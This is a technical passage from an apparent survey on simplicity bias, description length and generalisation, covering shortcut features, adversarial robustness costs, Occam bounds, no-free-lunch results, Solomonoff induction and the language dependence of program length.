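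The researchers proposed that whether a model uses a feature rather than a shortcut depends on how easily a network can extract the feature, compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut. They measured ease of extraction by prequential description length. In a controlled test, a network without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. When the true rule was whether a 1 appeared, which is about equally easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. It still failed when the true rule was whether the first and last numbers were equal, even with a large share of the examples contradicting the shortcut.

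Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained several pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences. The more easily a network could extract the true rule after pretraining, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. This supports the idea that a representation can make a predictor more robust by making the right feature easy to use. However, the researchers varied the share of counterexamples, not the sample size, so they did not test the thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained with rewards instead of labels.

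The controlled test also shows how far ease of extraction can differ from program length. The rules "the first number equals the last" and "the sequence contains a 1" are about equally short in an ordinary programming language, but the first had a prequential description length of about 398,000 bits, more than a thousand times that of the second.

Even the scale of a feature can decide which one a network uses. In a toy example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the input has two numbers. One is the true label, +1 or −1, times a strength β_c. The other is a shortcut, also +1 or −1, times a strength β_s. The shortcut agrees with the label with probability α. A linear model trained by gradient descent follows the shortcut if

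β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If α is 95%, the shortcut wins once it is about 11% stronger than the true feature. A φ that doubles one of the two numbers can therefore reverse the outcome, even though it hardly changes the length of any program and loses no information.

### Perturbed inputs and the cost of robustness

Small changes that people do not notice can make an accurate image classifier fail. People still recognise the altered images, so a robust predictor must exist. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed that a robust predictor may have to be more complex than one that is accurate but not robust, and constructed two tasks in which this is true.

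In one task, the label is +1 or −1, and each of many input numbers equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. With 100,000 numbers, the sign of their sum almost always matches the label, because the sum is typically about 2,000 in the label's direction. But an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Random changes of the same size barely change the sum, because they mostly cancel out. Nakkiran proves that no linear rule for this task is reliably robust to such an attacker.

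In this task, rounding every number to +1 or −1 before adding makes the same linear rule robust. Rounding is a representation with a very short program. "Simple" here means linear, so the example shows that a robust predictor can lie outside a restricted class, but not that it needs a much longer program.

The other task does show this. The label is h(z), where z is a string of n bits and h is a function that is very hard to compute. The input is z, preceded by a number that is 0.1 if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0. A program of a few bits can read the label off this number. An attacker who may change each number in the input by 0.1 can make the first number the same for both labels, and then the predictor has to compute h from z.

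If h is a random function of 20 bits, computing it for every input takes a program of about a million bits, because its output on each of the 2^20 inputs is an independent random bit. No representation can avoid this, since by the lower bound on the downstream program, φ can shorten g only by containing much of h. If h instead has a short program that runs for an exponentially long time, the robust predictor is short but too slow to be practical.

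Robust learning can also need far more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple data distribution in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), and their result holds for any training method or type of model.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a cost of robustness that applies to almost any kind of model. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a predictor's output changes as the input moves. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, and a predictor with Lipschitz constant Λ has to fit n of them. Leaving out constants, the argument is as follows:

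1. For many kinds of data in d dimensions, a smooth function takes almost the same value at most inputs. It can therefore be near +1 often or near −1 often, but not both, and the rarer of the two has probability at most e^(−d/Λ²).
2. A function chosen in advance therefore fits all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/Λ²).
3. There are fewer than 2^(B+1) programs of up to B bits. By the union bound, it is very unlikely that any of them fits unless B is at least about nd/Λ².

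With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a table of the labels takes 10,000 bits, but a predictor that fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1 takes about a million bits, because it has to store where every example lies as well as its label. Bubeck and Sellke state the result mainly for networks, which need about nd parameters instead of n to fit n examples in d dimensions this smoothly.

Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments on about 60,000 handwritten digits. If the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law predicts that a robust network needs roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at three million. They call this comparison highly speculative.

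The law applies to predictors whose training error is below the noise level, which means that they have memorised some of the noise. It shows that smooth memorisation takes many bits, but it does not show that a robust rule does. Without noise, a short and smooth rule may fit all the labels. When the labels are noisy, stopping training before the network fits the noise could avoid the need for a large model, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. A learner that minimises two-part description length also leaves random noise out of the predictor.

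Later papers changed the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that about n parameters may be enough for some other kinds of data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves versions of the law under a weaker assumption about how the inputs are distributed. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks. The law does not hold for some three-layer networks with unlimited weights. A single unlimited weight can store any number of bits, which is a reason to count bits instead of parameters.

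In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) extended the law to classifiers. A classifier's answers jump from one class to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. They instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. In experiments on digits and small photographs, this distance grew with the width of the network. They note that the results give no explicit bound on the error for a new source.

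Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), researchers trained classifiers to distinguish different numbers of classes and tested all of them on the same two-class task. Classifiers trained with more classes were slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs but less accurate on perturbed ones. Here "simple" means having few classes, so the result does not directly contradict the others.

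### When a short program is more robust

The same change to a network can improve its accuracy on data from a new source and reduce it on perturbed inputs. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted pretrained CLIP models, which match images with text, before training them further on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The adjustment made one model respond less to fine detail, which the researchers treat as a sign of simplicity. That model's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.3% on a shifted version of the test set but fell from 41.2% to 26.6% under a standard attack.

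The best adjustment differed between datasets and models, and one type of attack did not follow the pattern. Chang and colleagues also measured sensitivity to detail rather than program length. Still, their results cast doubt on the idea that one kind of simplicity could provide every kind of robustness.

For a new source, the fourth link holds if the robust feature has a shorter program than any shortcut and predicts the training labels at least as well, as long as no source-specific feature improves those predictions enough to offset its extra length. If a shortcut has a shorter program, the link holds only at sample sizes between the two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the link reverses because the preference for short programs selects the shortcut. If the shortcut is also as accurate on the training data as the robust feature, the link reverses at every sample size.

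When inputs are perturbed, the link between short programs and robustness holds if a short program can undo the perturbation, for example by rounding. The link reverses if the short program depends on a feature that an attacker can erase and computing the answer without that feature takes a long program. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which features will survive the change, which can't be determined from program length alone.

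## Why short programs should be expected to be right

The Occam bound holds for any prefix-free code that someone fixes before seeing the examples, including codes that give very short codewords to very intricate functions. Let h be a function of 20 bits whose 2^20 outputs came from coin tosses, so that its shortest program in an ordinary language takes about a million bits. A new code can use the codeword 0 for h and put a 1 in front of every other program's old codeword. This code is still prefix-free, but h now takes one bit and every other program is one bit longer than before.

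With 10,000 examples, the bound's added term for h is now 0.014. The guarantee is correct but of little use, because a function picked by coin tosses will disagree with about half the labels. Such a guarantee is useful only if the predictor has a short codeword and fits the sample.

In any code, there are far fewer short programs than ways to label a sample. Programs of at most 1,000 bits can perfectly fit fewer than one in 2^8,999 of the possible yes-or-no labellings of 10,000 examples. Anyone who relies on a code assumes that the true labels are among the few that its short programs fit. The bound limits the error if that assumption is right, but it gives no reason to prefer programs that are short in Python or LISP to h.

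### Small classes and simple predictors

The classical theorems of statistical learning theory avoid this problem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, because they concern the whole class of predictors a learner may return. The capacity of a class measures how freely its members can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, every member's training error is close to its expected error, and a lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. This is a reason to choose a low-capacity class without assuming that the world is simple.

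But a small class need not contain simple predictors. A thousand functions like h, each a million bits long, form a small class if someone lists them in advance. Picking one takes 10 bits, and the guarantee is the same as for a thousand short programs. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) differ only in the number α, yet their capacity is infinite. For any number of suitably placed points, some value of α makes the curve positive at exactly the points one wants. Short programs always form a small class because there are few of them, but the theorems' guarantees depend on the size of the class, not the length of the programs.

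Neural networks led researchers to consider individual predictors again. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted nearly all the labels. A class that can fit random labels has far too much capacity for the classical guarantee, but the same networks predict well when trained on the correct labels. Some learners even predict well after fitting noisy labels perfectly, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation.

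The hidden parity task shows how a program can fit noisy labels and still predict well. Suppose noise flips 1,000 of 10,000 labels. A program that contains the correct rule and a list of the 1,000 exceptions fits every label, and it almost always predicts the true label of a new input. The list makes the program about 91,500 bits long, so its Occam bound is vacuous. In 2021 Bartlett and colleagues described a similar structure in some linear models, where a smooth component predicts and a spiky one fits the noise.

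Countless other programs also fit all 10,000 labels but are useless on new inputs. A common explanation for why training doesn't produce them is that, among predictors that fit perfectly, it tends to find simple ones, and simple predictors are more likely to be right. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the second claim. They know of no theorem that connects a single predictor's simplicity to its performance on new data, and they doubt that there could be a robust one, because a predictor that is short in one encoding is always long in some other.

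The Occam bound looks like such a theorem because it applies to single programs, but Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that compression bounds are tight only if the predictors that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data. The example in which h has a one-bit name confirms this. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) accepts the mathematics but treats the match between real data and short programs as an observed fact that explains why networks generalise, whereas Sterkenburg and colleagues think the match itself needs explaining.

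### Learning when labels are random

Without such a match, a preference for short programs would not make predictions more accurate. Under David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples, averaged uniformly over all possible labellings. For yes-or-no labels, that accuracy is 50%. The labels a learner has seen then carry no information about the rest, so even after a million ones in a row, the next label is as likely to be a zero as a one.

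Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove a version based on program length. Suppose n labels are uniformly random, with C possible values each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor p has an average loss on these labels, in bits, of at least

log₂ C − ( K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c ) / n,

where c is a constant that depends on the language. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels and δ = 0.05, no program of 1,000 bits can bring the loss below about 0.90 bits per label, if one ignores c. Guessing gives a loss of 1.

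Random labels almost never have any description, including a two-part one, that is more than a few bits shorter than the labels themselves. Any bits that a predictor saves on the labels must therefore go into describing the predictor.

This argument relies only on counting programs, so it works in every language. It shows that learning requires labels with a short description in a language fixed in advance, but it doesn't identify which language.

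### What real data and trained networks have in common

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data have short descriptions in ordinary programming languages. They compressed Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the decompression program. After random shuffling, the same data compressed to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. The compressor had therefore used structure in both, more in the text than in the speech.

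These figures are for inputs, and a compressible input can still have an unpredictable label. The more relevant test measured the two-part description length of the labels, using a compressed network as the model. The total was well below the size of the uncompressed labels for most of the tabular datasets tested and for both CIFAR image datasets.

They also tested networks built for photographs on tables of data from areas such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each column into one pixel of an image. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the images lack the structure these networks exploit. The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds on their error were close to their test errors. This is good evidence that the same code can give short descriptions of the labels for quite different tasks.

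The evidence is weaker for data in general, because nobody publishes a benchmark on which every method fails. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the related possibility that datasets contain simple patterns partly because of how people classify, collect and tidy them. Goldblum and colleagues caution that their observations may not hold for every dataset.

The other half of their case is evidence that neural networks assign higher probability to simpler data. They generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. The probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as this complexity increased. Larger versions of GPT-3 assigned more probability to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

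GPT-3 may have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. Each model produced sequences of 100 binary symbols. The complexity of a sequence was the length of the shortest block that gives the sequence when repeated. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36, and sequences from untrained models averaged about 98.0. With 100,000 samples, this difference is statistically significant but tiny. After training, the averages fell to between 46 and 61. On this test, nearly all of the preference came from the training data.

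Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a stronger effect of the architecture in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They studied networks that classify strings of bits and calculated the prior, which is how probable each function is before training. They varied the prior by moving the networks between an ordered and a chaotic regime. They accurately predicted which functions training would find by combining the prior with the functions' errors on the data. They conclude that the networks' preference for functions of low Kolmogorov complexity exactly offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises.

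Seven bits have 128 possible values, so there are 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven bits. After a learner has seen the labels of 64 inputs, 2^64 functions still fit. If all of them are equally probable, each unseen input is as likely to be a yes as a no. Suppose instead that each function has weight 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, and that K is 30 for the true function. An unrelated function fits 64 labels by accident with probability 2^(−64), and all the weights add up to at most 1. The true function therefore outweighs all the unrelated ones together by a factor of about 2^34, or 17 billion. Functions that differ from it on a few inputs keep some weight, but they are right on nearly all inputs.

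The calculation fails if the true function has a complexity of 128 bits, because its weight is then no larger than that of a typical function that fits the data by accident. The preference for short programs is useful because the data are structured, which Mingard and colleagues name as the other half of their explanation.

Wilson concludes that a learner should be able to represent almost any function but prefer simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues tried this by mixing the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, with those of a large one, ViT, and penalising the use of the large one. GoogLeNet alone reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet collection, while ViT reached 72.0% and 81.1%. The mixture matched the better network on both, with 93.9% and 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reached 72.0%, against 75.2% for GoogLeNet.

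### Tasks on which the preference hurts

A preference for simple functions that works on average can still be wrong for a particular task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang et al., 2025) looked for such tasks by changing the activation function, the fixed curve that a network applies to each neuron's output. Earlier work had traced much of this preference to the usual choice, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers repeatedly trained networks with a given curve, measured their errors on held-out data, and adjusted the curve to reduce those errors.

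For classifying images, the search hardly improved on ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it arrived at a curve very like one already in wide use. On four other kinds of task, the new curves helped:

- **Predicting a quantity.** When networks had to output the number of an image's class as a quantity instead of choosing among classes, the new curves gave clearly better accuracy.
- **Tables.** Across 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. The new curves closed the gap.
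- **Shortcuts.** On images that joined a digit to a photograph, ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance from the photograph. A different curve shifted them towards the photograph, although the digit took over again if training went on long enough.
- **Arithmetic and similar operations.** Networks learned modular addition about ten times faster. A single curve learned on 22 such tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

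In most of these cases, the better networks computed more complex functions. But Teney and colleagues measure complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. Modular addition is very complex by this measure because its output keeps jumping back to zero, yet its program is a single line. So the result isn't evidence against short programs in an ordinary programming language. It shows that being simple for a ReLU network and being short in Python are different properties, and that either one can suit a task when the other doesn't.

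A short program can be wrong because it relies on a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem has resisted solution for decades, a very simple solution is probably a shortcut.

The boldest justification for preferring simplicity that Sterkenburg and colleagues consider is that the world itself is simple. The success of machine learning may be evidence for this, but then the claim can't also independently explain that success. A more modest option is to justify a preference field by field. For example, Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs share particular statistical regularities, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. The differences Teney and colleagues found between images, tables and arithmetic favour this more modest option.

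### What Solomonoff's prior guarantees

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of the 1960s was to use every program at once. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard formula. The prior weight of a string x of zeros and ones is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. To predict the next symbol, divide the weight of x followed by that symbol by the weight of x.

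Suppose a program of s bits generates the whole sequence. This program is part of the sum for every beginning of the sequence, so M never falls below 2^(−s) along it. M is also at most the product of all the probabilities that the method gave to the symbols as they arrived. Hence

Σ −log₂ M(next symbol | symbols so far) ≤ s.

The total loss is at most s bits, however long the sequence. Each time the method gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, it loses more than one bit. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, this happens fewer than 100 times. A similar result holds if the source is random but a program can compute its probabilities.

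This guarantee covers every pattern that a computer can produce. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's prior as a combination of Occam's preference for the simplest explanation and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the theorem weights all labellings equally, while Solomonoff's prior gives most of its weight to sequences with short programs.

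The guarantee still depends on s. If s is ten million, it allows ten million bad predictions, and it gives no reason to expect s to be small. The method is also uncomputable. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) examines the claim that the prior provides a foundation for Occam's razor and argues that there is no universal prior, just as there is no universal learning method. On this view, any justification of a prediction is relative to a starting point.

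### How large the constant can be

Solomonoff's prior also depends on the language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses that different universal machines give different priors and predictions, although the predictions converge as data accumulate. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes s by at most a constant. The practical question is how much data is needed to make that constant negligible.

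The theorem sets no upper limit on the constant. Python with the one-bit name for h added is still a universal language. A translator from Python to this new language takes one bit, but a translator in the other direction must contain h, which takes about a million bits. Replacing h with a more complex function can make the constant arbitrarily large.

Kolmogorov guessed that the constant is hundreds of bits for languages that people actually use. The table shows how a constant of 300 bits or a million bits could affect a learner who wants an error of at most 5%.

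| Constant | Possible change in a function's prior weight | Possible extra examples under the Occam bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | A factor of 10^90 | About 4,200 |
| 1,000,000 bits | A factor of 10^301,030 | About 14 million |

People most often appeal to simplicity when adapting a pretrained model with very few labels. For someone with 50 labels, needing a few thousand examples is a serious problem, though it would be a minor one when training an image classifier from scratch.

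Excluding odd languages by allowing only those with short interpreters still requires choosing a language, because an interpreter's length depends on the language it is written in. Theories of intelligent agents have the same problem. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) cites Jan Leike's result that AIXI, an idealised agent based on Solomonoff's prior, is optimal only relative to a particular universal machine.

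### Choosing the weakest hypothesis

If length depends on the language, perhaps learners should judge a hypothesis by what it permits and not by how it is written, as Bennett (2023) proposes in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*. Bennett starts from a finite vocabulary of basic facts, each true or false of any state of the world. A statement is a set of these facts that can be true together. Its length is the number of facts it contains, and its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain it. "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, because it rules out almost everything.

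One of Bennett's examples has six possible cases and two hypotheses that fit the observations. The first hypothesis consists of the fact z and is compatible with two of the cases. The second consists of the facts j and k and is compatible with four. Choosing by description length selects the first hypothesis because it is shorter, while choosing by weakness selects the second because it is compatible with more cases.

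Bennett tested the two criteria on binary arithmetic. Each string had four bits of input and four bits of output, which gives 16 correct strings for addition and 16 for multiplication. A program took some of them and found the weakest logical formula that fit them and the shortest one. It then had to reconstruct all 16 strings with one bit position missing. The table shows how often it got all 16 right.

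| Operation | Strings seen | Weakest formula | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The factor of 5 is based on very few successes, and the factor of 1.1 is within the margin of error. With 10 or 14 strings, the weakest formula succeeded two to three times as often, which is a substantial advantage. However, the formulas were written in propositional logic over eight bits, which can express "add the two numbers" only by spelling out the logic. The experiment therefore does not compare weakness with program length in a universal language.

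Bennett also offers a proof that weakness is the best criterion if all tasks are equally probable. This is surprising, because equal probability is the condition under which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any advantage. The conflict seems to arise because the proof counts every set of further correct answers that a hypothesis would permit as a success for that hypothesis, which favours permissive hypotheses. But by Bennett's own definition, a hypothesis solves a task only if it permits the correct answers and no others. For any given set of situations, each hypothesis then solves exactly one task, and weakness confers no advantage. The experimental results don't depend on the proof, but they come from arithmetic, a highly structured task.

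Weakness also depends on the choice of language, because it counts statements in a particular vocabulary. Bennett accepts a similar point about length in a later paper. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, a single fact can express any behaviour, so all behaviours are equally simple. They differ in length only when the vocabulary is restricted.

### Counting every program for a function

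A smaller repair keeps program length but drops the focus on the shortest program. Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposes to measure the complexity of a function f by

−log₂ Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p that compute f. Two programs of 17 bits then count as much as one of 16 bits. Three programs of 5 bits give a complexity of 3.4 bits, so their function is simpler than one with a single 4-bit program, although its shortest program is longer.

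The motivation for the new measure is that some choices in a program are arbitrary. A program that draws a room must put the origin of its coordinates somewhere. If every origin gives an equally good program, the bits that specify the origin should not count as complexity. Soares adds that physical laws seem to require many such arbitrary conventions, and takes this as evidence for the measure.

Readers pointed out that specialists already knew the idea, which is built into Solomonoff's prior. It also differs from Kolmogorov complexity by at most a language-dependent constant for finite strings, though one reader noted that this bound does not extend to infinite sequences.

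The idea is more useful for neural networks, which involve many arbitrary choices. Reordering the 100 neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. There are 100! possible orders, so a code that writes out all the weights uses about 525 bits to record an order that makes no difference. The Occam bound allows us to leave out these bits, because the sums for different functions still add up to at most 1. PAC-Bayes bounds allow a similar reduction when many weight settings work equally well.

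Counting all programs corrects for redundancy within a language. The one-bit name for h would still make h simple.

### A representation as a choice of language

Choosing a representation φ has the same effect as adding names to a language. In the hidden parity task, a φ that computes 16 parities gives short names to 16 functions. By the Kraft inequality, other functions must then have longer names. For example, each of the 16 parities can have a 5-bit codeword if every other program becomes one bit longer.

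With 10,000 examples, this code lowers the bound's added term from 0.060 to 0.018 if the task is one of the 16 parities, and raises it by only 0.0003 if it is not. Adding a representation to a language can therefore help much more than it hurts, provided that programs can still use the raw input. This is a good argument for Wilson's advice to prefer some functions without excluding the rest, and it makes dependence on the language less serious than it first appears. A learner can combine a thousand representations using about 10 bits for each, but it gains almost nothing if none of them suits the task.

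So calling φ good assumes something about the tasks. In Wilson's description of representation learning, a network learns which inputs to treat as similar, and the right notion of similarity depends on the task. Two photographs of different people facing the same way should be close together if the task is to judge the angle of a face, and far apart if it is to recognise the person. A φ suited to one of these tasks gives short programs for it and may make the other harder.

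Bennett (2024) uses the same point to explain why short hypotheses so often succeed. People and organisms develop vocabularies that suit their goals, and in such a vocabulary the hypotheses that generalise tend to be short. Brevity and success go together because the choice of vocabulary produces both, much as ambulance passengers die more often because they are badly injured, not because of the ambulance. Bennett's argument relies on the claim that weakness is the true cause of generalisation, which is doubtful, but the explanation works without it, since people do fit their vocabularies to their goals, as when programmers give short names to the operations they need most.

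Experiments on tabular data are consistent with this. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for photographs gave table labels much shorter descriptions than random labels would have, so a description language that suits photographs also partly suits tables. Teney and colleagues compared similar networks with decision trees rather than with chance, and found that the networks' language was not the best one for tables.

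The choice of φ can be tested, unlike the choice of a universal machine. After training φ on many tasks, we can check whether the programs applied after φ stay short on further tasks. Baxter's theorem on learning a shared representation turns a record of short programs on past tasks into a guarantee about new ones, provided they come from the same source.
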